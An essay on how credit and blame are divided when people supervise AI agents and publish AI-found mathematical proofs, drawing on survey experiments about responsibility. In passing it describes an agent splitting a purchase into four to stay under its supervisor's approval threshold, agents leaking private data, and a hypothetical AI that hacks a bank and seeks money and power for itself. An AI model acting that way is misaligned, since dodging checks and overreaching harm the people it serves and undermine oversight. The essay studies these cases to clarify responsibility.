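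Data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are closer to Ruth's situation. New users let it run without approving individual steps in about 20 percent of sessions, and this share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

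People seem to move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. Experienced users who choose their interruptions well may deserve more credit than beginners who approve every step. But the figures don't show whether the interruptions improved the work, and experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

### Questions for judging a supervisor's credit

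1. What exactly does she want credit for? "Forty laptops within budget" and "these particular laptops" can have different answers.
2. How often would the same agent have succeeded with someone who passed on the request and accepted whatever came back? Without at least a rough estimate, it is easy to give her credit for the agent's reliability.
3. Who chose the agent and wrote the limits? If she did, and had good reasons, the difference they made counts towards her credit.
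4. What did she see, and could she still change the result when she saw it?
5. Did she exercise her competence on this occasion? Orders she refused for good reasons are strong evidence. If there was nothing to refuse, look at whether she caught faults in similar runs, including any that someone planted.
6. How much good work did she spoil? A supervisor who cancels many sound orders may add nothing overall, even if she catches most of the bad ones.
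7. Which parts of the success did her instructions or corrections explain, and which would have been the same if she had wanted something else?
8. Did any part of it depend on a coincidence, such as a crashed payment page?
9. Would the answers change if she had been in a different position relative to the loop? If she approved every order but the answers to the earlier questions are poor, the approvals shouldn't raise her credit.

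## Who gets credit for mathematics proved by AI

In 2026, AI systems settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and mathematicians began to argue about whose names belong on the proofs. Credit for a traditional paper is usually clear because the same few people chose the problem, found the proof, checked it and understood it. When an AI system finds the proof, different people may do the other three, or nobody may do them, so we have to judge credit for each separately.

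### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems to the internal model that produced the results (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

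The people who wrote the prompts took no part in the work while the model ran, and a single prompt gave them no chance to correct its method. The result had to answer the stated problem correctly, and the mathematicians who posed the problem had already mostly set that requirement. For most of these results, then, whoever typed the prompt did little more than pass on a request and deserves almost no credit for finding the proof.

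OpenAI says in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its mathematicians hadn't expected the model to advance so fast. Their surprise suggests that they weren't steering the model from proof to proof, though it doesn't rule out giving them credit.

The 372 problems are about 9 percent of those the model attempted, so someone or something had to separate the successes from the failures. If OpenAI's staff did this with judgement, it may be their best claim to credit. But the sorting missed some errors. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error, which broke the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Three out of 722 is a small proportion,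 but it counts only errors found within days.

Once the manuscripts were public, any expert could notice an error, but only OpenAI could revise or withdraw them. It did so quickly, and this was real supervision, although it came after publication. Like the treasurer's ledger, a manuscript is easy to correct until someone relies on it. Two of the three withdrawn papers failed because they relied on a faulty one.

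According to 金融界, a group of professional mathematicians objected that nobody in the field had asked for this work. That is only partly fair, because mathematicians had posed many of the questions, even if they hadn't asked for hundreds of answers at once. The group also wants mathematics to centre on human understanding, and the release left much still to be understood. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called it "the beginning, not the completion". The company plans to fund workshops on understanding major results that AI has produced. Anyone who works out why one of the proofs works and explains it to others can earn credit for that, even if they had no part in finding the proof.

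### The invariant subspace problem

When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is. The axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation, meaning a flat piece of the space that the rotation maps into itself. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space. A Hilbert space is a version of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles, and a bounded linear operator is, roughly, a rule that moves points without stretching any of them beyond a fixed factor.

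On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026), and Claude is its author. An internal Claude model found the argument, and Anthropic researchers then read and confirmed it and improved the presentation, according to *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026).

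The problem was already famous, so whoever gave it to the model deserves little credit for choosing it. The researchers have a much better claim to credit for checking the proof. Five pages is short enough for an expert to read line by line, and if the researchers would have caught a false step, their reading made the published result more trustworthy. They probably also came to understand the argument. But they checked the proof after it was finished, so they would share the credit for finding it only if they had also shaped the search, for example by suggesting the construction or by rejecting earlier attempts for reasons that led the model to a better one.

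### What a computer-checked proof changes

Anthropic also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The writer spells out every step, and a small program called a kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A sign error would normally make the check fail. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of its results, but presumably had no complete ones for the three manuscripts it withdrew.

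Go Check Yourself rebuilt Anthropic's formal proof from scratch and ran it through three different kernels. It found no gaps (marked "sorry" in Lean) and no axioms beyond three standard ones. It also traced the formal statement back to basic definitions to check that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces that have lengths but not necessarily angles. A correct formal proof about a Banach space could therefore have passed every kernel without settling the problem.

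The statement of a theorem is like an outcome corridor, and the ban on gaps and extra axioms is like a means corridor. Lean enforces both, much as a purchasing account could enforce Ruth's list of approved sellers. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians meant. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), a set of recommendations by mathematicians and scholars from related fields, also says that the difficulty with formal proofs is translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one. With formal checking, a supervisor therefore needs to be able to state the result correctly rather than follow the argument.

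A result can therefore be secure even if nobody has applied any expertise to the argument. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, working with Claude. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the announcement was four pages long and the formal proof was 17 million lines. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish the proof.

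Someone who insists on a formal check deserves some credit for the correctness of what they publish, because they would have rejected a false proof. But that credit is modest, because the proof checker's kernel detects the errors, and most of the credit for its reliability belongs to the people who built it. Anyone can run it, including people who can't follow the proof. A correct proof of a hard theorem used to be strong evidence that its authors understood it, but it no longer is if they have an AI system and a proof checker.

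Najib Idrissi, a mathematician who uses language models heavily in his research, checks a promising argument by asking two or three other models what is wrong with it and then reading it critically himself. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026), he says that the models' agreement doesn't establish that an argument is correct, though their objections often save him time. His method is less reliable than Lean's kernel, but he has to use his own competence to judge the argument, so he earns more credit for checking it than someone who only runs Lean.

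### Elliptic curves of high rank

The third case needs even less trust in whoever did the work. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a cubic equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1. Some of its points have coordinates that are whole numbers or fractions, and drawing a line through two of these points usually produces a third. The rank of a curve is roughly the number of independent points needed to generate all the others this way. Curves of high rank are hard to find. In 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29, the first improvement on the record in eighteen years.

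The research organisation Epoch AI listed finding an elliptic curve of rank at least 30 as an open problem for AI, hoping that any solution would come from a useful new idea. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* now marks the problem as solved by AI and credits the curve to "Claude, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell". The same team posted a curve of rank at least 31 on 23 August 2026. Bischoff writes in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude took days to break a record that took mathematicians years.

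But the new idea Epoch AI had hoped for doesn't seem to have been necessary. The year's AI-assisted searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column, which presented the race as a sign of AI's current limits. Elkies didn't guide Claude's search, so his contribution was less direct than a supervisor's. Still, his technique shaped how the search worked, which gives him a better claim to credit than the friend who lends a painter a studio. The credit line for the rank-30 curve doesn't mention him.

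People can check these curves without judging how they were found. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* gives the equation of the rank-31 curve and lists 31 points. With the right software, anyone can confirm that the points lie on the curve and are independent. If a point were wrong, the submitter could look for another, and the error would have had no irreversible effects.

In October, Elkies and Klagsbrun took back the record with Samuel Li, as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on the social network Mathstodon. Their curve has rank at least 32. The record page, Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32*, lists only the three of them, although Quanta Magazine counts the searches up to rank 32 as AI-assisted. The credit lines vary even for the same people. Claude is listed first for the rank-30 curve and Alpöge for the Riemann hypothesis, while the leaderboard lists Howell as the submitter of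 the rank-31 curve. To judge how much credit each deserves, we would need to know who decided where to search and who recognised a dead end, which we can't learn from a list of names.

The table separates the four kinds of credit in each case.

| | OpenAI's manuscripts | Invariant subspace problem | Curves of rank 30 and 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing the problem** | Mathematicians posed the problems, and OpenAI selected about 4,000 | Mathematicians posed it decades ago | A long-standing contest, with a target of 30 set by Epoch AI |
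| **Finding the answer** | The model, mostly after one prompt | The model | Claude, with Alpöge and Howell, using Elkies's technique |
| **Checking it** | Lean for many results, human readers for others | Anthropic's researchers, Lean and an outside audit | Anyone with the points and suitable software |
| **Understanding it** | Largely still to do | Probably the researchers who confirmed it | Elkies and others already understood the technique |

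### Whose name goes on the paper

#### Only humans

The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed, reserves authorship for people. It says that "credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans", not to automated systems. One reason is that authors have always taken both credit for a discovery and responsibility for its correctness, and mathematicians judge merit on that basis. Another is that AI models learn from published mathematics and often fail to cite it, so crediting the model would hide the people whose work it used.

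The first reason is a good argument for having a human take responsibility for each paper, but a weaker one about credit. Someone who types one prompt and signs the result has accepted responsibility for the proof, but their competence may not explain it. As with Ruth and her agent, denying credit to the AI system doesn't transfer it to the user. The declaration also asks authors to disclose the tools they used, which would at least let readers work out how much credit to discount.

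In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman objects to the second reason. Mathematicians normally cite the results they use directly, but not everything behind those results. As AI-generated proofs build on other AI-generated proofs, the human work underneath will no longer be cited, and he doesn't see how the declaration's recommendations would prevent this. The declaration does tell authors to actively try to find and credit their sources. That should help with a contribution like Elkies's technique, which the searches used directly, but probably not with work much further back.

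#### The company or the model

OpenAI signs its manuscripts as a company. A company can carry out an author's duties after publication, as OpenAI did when it corrected and withdrew papers. But the company's name covers everyone from the person who selected the problems to the person who typed the prompts, so nobody can tell whose competence mattered.

Anthropic credits its model by name. The best argument for this is accuracy, because Claude found the invariant subspace argument and naming a researcher instead would suggest that a person had found it. But a reader who finds an error ten years from now will need a person to write to. Claude is also the name of a product, and the Leiden Declaration warns that AI companies use mathematics to advertise.

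*What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, reports that four physicists tried a compromise in February 2026 by listing Kevin Weil, a product manager at OpenAI, as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. This reverses the usual proxy relationship, since a person stands in for the system. Naming a representative gives readers someone to contact, but it isn't evidence that he contributed to the work.

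Conferences have mostly agreed with the Leiden Declaration on authorship while relaxing their rules on using AI. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026. For 2027 it will allow such text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility, but AI systems still can't be authors (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*).

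#### Credit for what is left over

In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026), the mathematician Qi Guo proposes grading the human contribution instead of arguing about authorship. He would subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the willingness to take responsibility.

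This works well for deciding what a paper adds to mathematics, but it is too harsh as a measure of credit. A surgeon still deserves credit when an equally good surgeon was on duty. Similarly, a student who proves a lemma unaided has exercised real competence, even if a model could have proved it in a minute. The measure would also reduce her credit for work she has already done as models improve. Taking responsibility also seems out of place in Guo's list, since a person can take responsibility for a proof that they had no part in finding and don't understand.

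András Juhász argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether humans or AI systems make the discoveries. Credit matters less on that view, which may be right about the purpose of mathematics, but universities still have to decide whom to hire. They would learn more from a short statement of who chose the problem, found the proof, checked it and can explain it than from any of the three kinds of byline.

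### Explaining the work on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is testing a rule about the last of these. For its 2027 meeting, every paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one human author explains the problem, its context, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties it overcomes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides but require them to present the work themselves. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

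The organisers' reasons, given in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, are that AI has made it much easier for people to solve important problems in papers they don't understand, and that a conference is little use as a meeting place if speakers can't answer basic questions. STOC also limits each author to five papers, publishes every submission and names the authors so that they stand behind their work. Its call for papers requires all listed authors to be human. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

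The video is a reasonable but imperfect test of understanding. Only one author has to appear, so the others could understand nothing. Viewers also can't question a recording, although unanswered questions were one of the committee's main worries. A fluent author could read out an explanation that an AI system wrote. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) recommend in *Mathematics of the Future* that universities rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when they hire mathematicians. These are harder to fake because an examiner or audience member can ask what happens if an assumption is dropped.

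The video is a poor test of supervision. Suppose Hana gives a model one prompt and gets a correct proof. The videos are due two weeks after the papers, and she spends those weeks using the model to learn the argument. Her talk is excellent. Yusuf spends two months on another problem. He tests the model's claims on small cases, rejects four flawed arguments, and has the fifth formally checked. He is sure the proof is correct, but he can't clearly explain why its central construction works, and his talk is poor. Hana deserves credit for understanding her result, but she didn't supervise the work. Yusuf did supervise his, and a reviewer could reject his paper because of the video.

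Understanding does make some supervision possible. After her two weeks, Hana would probably notice an error in a similar proof that she would have missed before. But the video can't show whether she would have noticed an error in this proof before she submitted it. To find out, a reviewer could give her a version of the proof with a planted error, or ask which of the model's arguments she rejected and why. STOC suggests that every paper include a paragraph on how the authors used AI. Yusuf could use it to describe the four arguments he rejected, but Hana could report only her prompt.

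## Blame, and how people judge humans and AI agents

Someone who gets a proof from one prompt and publishes it under her own name earns almost no credit if it is right. Other mathematicians could still reasonably blame her for an error, because she could have had somebody check the proof.

### The credit–blame asymmetry

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that this pattern is general. According to traditional theories of blame, people can be responsible for a bad outcome they never intended if they were reckless or negligent. To deserve credit for a good outcome, they have to put in effort, show talent or make some sacrifice. A large language model reduces the effort and talent its user needs, but the user still owes other people the same care. A student deserves little credit for handing in a good exam essay that a model generated.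 But if someone posts generated medical advice without checking it and it harms a reader, she can deserve as much blame as if she had written it herself.

Credit and blame use different comparisons, so we don't need a special rule for AI to explain this. Martin, who approves every order within two seconds, gets no credit for the 80 acceptable purchases in 100, because his agent would have made them without his judgement. For blame, we compare him with a careful approver, who would have raised the total to 92. If his job requires that much care, he can be to blame for 12 of the 20 failures.

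The asymmetry is smaller for a competent supervisor. The careful approver deserves credit for the 12 purchases she rescues and probably no blame for the eight failures that remain. However, she can earn less credit if the agent is better, and she is still just as much to blame for any failure she carelessly lets through. Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that people whose job is to supervise AI could end up responsible for its failures but get little credit for its successes.

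### Experiments on credit and blame

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore that tested whether the public sees the same asymmetry. Participants read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin wrote the post unaided, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a personalised model that developers had trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post either helped many people or spread harmful disinformation. Each participant read one version and rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

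| Country | Change in credit with a standard model, compared with unaided writing | Change in blame |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 points | +11.4 points |
| United States | −24.7 points | +5.5 points (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 points | −3.1 points (not significant) |

Using a standard model reduced Robin's credit in all three countries but did not significantly reduce the blame in any of them. (A programming error spoiled the data on unaided writing in Singapore.) This supports the asymmetry. Earp and colleagues also found that blame ratings were higher than credit ratings throughout, but that is weaker evidence because participants gave the two ratings on different scales.

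Robin got 14 to 18 points more credit for using the personalised model than the standard one in the UK, the US and Singapore, but only five points more in China, a difference that was not significant. In the three countries where the study compared the personalised model with writing unaided, Robin did not get significantly less credit for using the model. The type of model made no significant difference to blame except in China, where the difference disappeared after controls for participants' experience with AI and attitudes to it.

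Robin only skims the post in every version, so the extra credit can't be for supervision. Participants' comments suggest it is for Robin's earlier writing. In that respect a personalised model is closer to Otto's notebook, which contains his own writing, than to the treasurer's agent. The researchers never varied how well Robin checked the post, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people give credit for supervisory know-how.

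*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports a newer experiment, in which people made generous or selfish decisions on advice from an AI system or another person. Participants divided responsibility between the adviser and the person who decided, with higher scores meaning more for the adviser. With an AI adviser, the average score was 35.0 for generous decisions and 35.7 for selfish ones. With a human adviser, the averages were 37.5 and 37.8. Participants therefore divided responsibility in nearly the same way whether the decision was generous or selfish. This suggests that the asymmetry may not appear in every kind of judgement, but it doesn't refute the asymmetry, because participants rated responsibility in general rather than credit and blame.

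In the same results, people shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports a similar pattern for failures. Participants imagined assessing loan applications with a colleague or an AI system, then learned that the outcome was bad. They took more responsibility when they worked with the AI system.

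### An AI system that hacks a bank

Unlike these experiments, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied who chose the method. In its story, an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. In one version, a user called Henry Brown tells the AI system to make money quickly by breaking into the accounts. In another, he tells it only to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack the bank. In a third, he only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI system decides to seek money and power for itself. Participants in Britain and the US rated, from 0 to 100, how far Henry and the AI system each caused the losses and deserved blame for them.

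| Version | Cause: Henry | Cause: AI | Blame: Henry | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry sets the goal and the means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Henry sets the goal, the AI sets the means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI sets both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The ratings changed sharply when the AI system chose the means, but there was no significant further change when it chose the goal too. (The sample sizes don't add up. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people but analysing groups of 54, 56 and 52, which makes 162. An error of that size is unlikely to explain gaps of 25 points or more.)

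This seems to support the emphasis on means corridors, since participants saw the result as much more Henry's doing when he had specified how to achieve it. But when Henry specified the method, he was also ordering a crime, and the story called him "malicious". Participants may have been reacting to the crime and the label rather than to who chose the means. A better test would have him specify a harmless method that goes wrong. Another useful version would have him forbid anything illegal and the AI system disobey, because none of the existing versions shows him setting a limit.

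#### Swapping the roles

Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. When the AI system told him to hack the bank, his average blame was 87, the same as when he had given that order himself, and the AI system's was 57. When it told him only to make money quickly and he chose to hack, his average blame was 94 and the AI system's was 26.

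Across all four roles, participants blamed the human between 20 and 40 points more than the AI system for the same contribution. For choosing to hack, Henry's blame rating was 94 and the AI system's was 74. For giving the vague instruction, Henry's was 50 and the AI system's was 26. Carro and Lagnado suggest this is because an AI system following an order seems to lack the autonomy of a person, who could have refused.

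#### Adding a developer

Another experiment added the company that developed the AI system. In the version where the AI system chose to hack, the developer hadn't done enough security testing. Henry had gone grocery shopping and left the system unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously. The developer received the most blame, at 82, followed by the AI system at 68 and Henry at 36.

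Henry's blame was surprisingly lower than the 50 he got in the earlier story, which didn't mention his leaving. But the new story also added the developer's negligence and left out Henry's political campaign. His leaving may have raised his blame while the developer's negligence lowered it by more. When Henry ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the system knowing that it could suggest attacks on banks, the ratings were 88 for Henry, 78 for the developer and 49 for the AI system.

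In the last experiment, the story divided the AI system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the model and the tool chose the method, Henry's blame fell to 28, while the model received 70 and the tool 79.

### Why opinions don't settle desert

Henry did the same thing whether the story described one AI system or two components, so it is hard to see why he would deserve 50 points of blame in one case and 28 in the other. Only one of the stories mentioned his political campaign, but that probably explains little of the drop, because his blame averaged 45 in Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, which also left out the campaign.

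The result is even stranger in the version where the AI system chose everything. Henry only talked about his plans, yet he received 49 points of blame, almost exactly as much as when he asked for money. Perhaps participants felt that someone must be at fault, or suspected him of more than the story said. Their average rating is evidence of what people think about Henry, but to argue that he deserves the blame, we would have to identify something he did wrong.

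Carro and Lagnado present their work as descriptive and make no claim about what Henry deserves. They consider it useful because courts rely partly on common sense when they decide what caused a harm. All their stories end in harm, so they can't show how people would give credit. If Henry's vague request had led to a brilliant, lawful investment, the asymmetry predicts that he would get much less credit than the 50 points of blame he got for the hacking.

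### The moral crumple zone

Such opinions can have serious consequences in court, where a jury may blame an AI system that can't be a defendant or pay compensation. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the system and the system itself. Thirty-six percent assigned some fault to the system. The researchers then explained that the system wasn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

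In between 27 and 73 percent of the judgements that had blamed the AI system, depending on how the researchers calculated it, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user rather than the company. This could leave victims without compensation, because under a rule called contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1 percent at fault gets none.

Nguyen and colleagues connect this with Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisation behind it.

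Nadia could easily end up in this position. Suppose the furniture shop gives her ten agents to watch, and she doesn't notice when one of them reveals a customer's address. Her name is on the oversight rota, so the shop says she failed to stop it. But no one could have read all 2,000 of the day's actions properly, and the people who planned her workload could have known that. She is in a crumple zone if the shop blames her for missing what a careful person in her job would have missed.

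Martin isn't in one, because he could read the orders but doesn't. The two might look alike in a log, since each let a bad action through. To tell them apart, someone has to find out how much time, information and authority each had.

#### Whether overseers feel responsible

Overseers' own feelings aren't a reliable guide to their control either. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions each time, but an AI system disabled those it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

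People with one choice felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had less influence on the crash and understood it less. The other three groups felt about equally responsible, which is encouraging for designers who want to remove dangerous options without making overseers feel irrelevant. However, only the single choice significantly improved people's decisions.

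The researchers made every action in the last emergency lead to a crash so that everyone would experience at least one failure, and they asked about responsibility afterwards. People with several options could do no more to prevent that crash than people with one. The result suggests that merely having options can make people feel responsible for outcomes they don't control, although some may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have prevented. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", and that overseers can become scapegoats.

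### Answering for harm without being at fault

If we stop blaming people in Nadia's position, the customer whose address got out still needs an explanation from somebody. Baum and colleagues separate that need from blame. Someone who is answerable for a harm has a duty to explain and justify what happened when a person with the standing to ask requests it. Their version, strict moral answerability, builds on work by co-author Maximilian Kiener. "Strict" comes from criminal law, where a strict offence requires no intention, recklessness or negligence. Similarly, a supervisor can be answerable for a harm without having been at fault.

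Suppose the head of the research group gave her agent sensible rules about confidential work and read its logs regularly, but the agent still exposed a colleague's unpublished manuscript through a kind of exchange nobody had foreseen. The colleague is entitled to ask her about it, even if no one can work out why the agent did it.

She could reply by justifying what happened, showing that nothing was wrong with it, or by excusing it, accepting that something was wrong but explaining why she isn't to blame. She could also argue that the harm was outside her responsibilities or that her agent didn't cause it. If none of these is true, she can acknowledge what happened and apologise. People may still blame her if she can neither justify nor excuse it.

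The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. The head had no such opportunity when her agent sent the manuscript, because she couldn't have foreseen it. Kiener replies that she had one earlier. She knew confidential work might leak, and taking precautions was a way of responding to the reasons against leaks.

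This reply is convincing about leaks in general, but it depends on how broadly we describe the harm. The head had an opportunity to guard against leaks, but not against this particular exchange. If we describe the harm as broadly as "harm from using an agent", everyone who uses one had an earlier opportunity to prevent it. Baum and colleagues limit answerability to harms a person's role requires her to guard against. This limit helps when the role is well established, like supervising students, but it helps less when nobody has decided what the role of an agent's supervisor includes.

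### Four ways oversight can fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures of oversight and sort them by the stages of setting an agenda for the agent, running it and inspecting the run. The table applies their list to Ruth, who is buying laptops through an agent. The provider is the company that supplies the agent.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What it could mean for Ruth | Who answers for it |
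|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The supervisor's instructions are incomplete or unsuitable | She forgets to say which keyboards the staff need | Ruth |
| Translation | The system doesn't put the instructions into a form the agent can use | It keeps her £10,000 threshold but drops the reason she gave for it | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't act on the instructions | It buys from a shop that isn't on her list | The provider |
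| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the run with the instructions | She never reads the log, or the log doesn't name the sellers | Ruth if she skipped it, the provider if the log was inadequate |

The list helps people direct their questions to the party that could have prevented the failure. When one company both builds and runs an agent, as Anthropic did when its model sent the false tip to the police, questions about all four failures go to that company.

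Some failures fit more than one category. Ruth's agent split its order into four to stay below her threshold. The provider could call that a specification failure, because she should have set a limit on total spending. Ruth could call it a compliance failure, because the agent avoided a check it had reason to know she wanted. Her case is much stronger if she gave her reason for the threshold.

The list also has no separate entry for failing to notice or stop something during a run, because Baum and colleagues are mainly concerned with supervisors who aren't watching. We would have to add one for Nadia, who is on the loop. She would answer for the failure if she wasn't paying attention, and her employer would if it gave her too many agents to watch.

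### A gap or an abundance of responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. He described cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in Calderonio 2025, *The Start Button Problem*). Philosophers still disagree about whether such a gap exists. Calderonio lists Sven Nyholm among those who think it exists but we can close it, and Peter Königs among those who deny it exists.

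Calderonio's own example is a factory that makes cars automatically when someone presses a start button. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots redesign the car to do without it. If the new design turns out to be dangerous, Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible, because they could neither foresee nor control the change. But he also denies that the robots decided anything, because they only ran a program that let them adapt, so his account seems to leave nobody fully responsible.

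Kiener argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead. In the factory, the owner may have to answer for running the robots without an inspection, and the manufacturer for letting them change a design without approval. Both can be fully answerable at once, so the difficulty is deciding whom to ask first. The person who pressed the button may have little to answer for if the job gave them no chance to take precautions.

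The two claims are less opposed than they sound, because Matthias's gap is most worrying for blame, while Kiener's abundance is of duties to explain. Several people could owe an explanation for the dangerous car but all have a good excuse, leaving a customer with no one to blame. It is also unclear who should pay for the damage. Baum and colleagues say their account identifies parties people can make claims against, but doesn't settle who owes compensation.

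Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants kept holding humans responsible even when the AI system chose the method. But the responsibility gap is a claim about whether such blame is justified, and people can blame someone without justification. The results suggest only that people will usually blame someone even when no one can justifiably be blamed, which is a reason to worry about crumple zones.

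Credit is not similarly abundant. A person can become answerable by taking on a role, but earns credit only by exercising competence. If the factory's improvised design turned out to be brilliant, the owner would still be answerable for it but wouldn't deserve praise for the idea.

### Whether lack of know-how is an excuse

When a supervisor fails to stop a harm because she didn't know how, members of the public don't always excuse her, and some treat her lack of know-how as the fault. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants who judged scenes of AI systems behaving badly often also faulted the person using the system. They thought users had a responsibility to understand what it could and couldn't do, and one blamed a user for not giving "clear parameters". Others blamed the programmer.

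They are right about some people. Lena installs whatever program her agent writes, although she can't tell a good refund program from a bad one. Suppose the theatre lets her choose whether to take the job, she takes it, and the program exposes customers' card details. She couldn't have found the flaw herself at the time, but she could have asked Omar to look at the code or turned the job down. She was at fault for taking the job without getting help when she couldn't supervise the work herself, much as someone who can't drive is at fault for taking the car out, whether or not they crash.

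If the theatre had ordered her to approve the code after she said she didn't understand it, most of the fault would lie with her managers. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act already expects organisations to choose competent overseers, so appointing an incompetent one would be the organisation's own failure. If she had claimed to understand the code to get the job, she would share the blame.

Not knowing is a better excuse when no competent supervisor would have known either. If the program contains a flaw that even security specialists hadn't heard of, the theatre's manager may have done everything her role required. She should still explain to the customers what happened, but they would have no reason to blame her for missing it.

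A supervisor with more know-how can also be blamed for more. Omar would probably have noticed the exposed card details if he had read the code, so he has no excuse for approving it unread. If Lena's ignorance excused her completely, supervisors could avoid blame by learning as little as possible. Asking whether she should have taken the job removes that incentive, because she then has to explain why she didn't learn more or ask someone who knew.

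The same reasoning applies to people who decide to use an agent that nobody can supervise adequately. Baum and colleagues argue that such people should wait to use it in high-risk work until someone can. If they use it anyway and it causes harm, the person watching it may be excused because nobody could have caught the problem, but those who knew it couldn't be supervised adequately when they chose to use it don't have that excuse.
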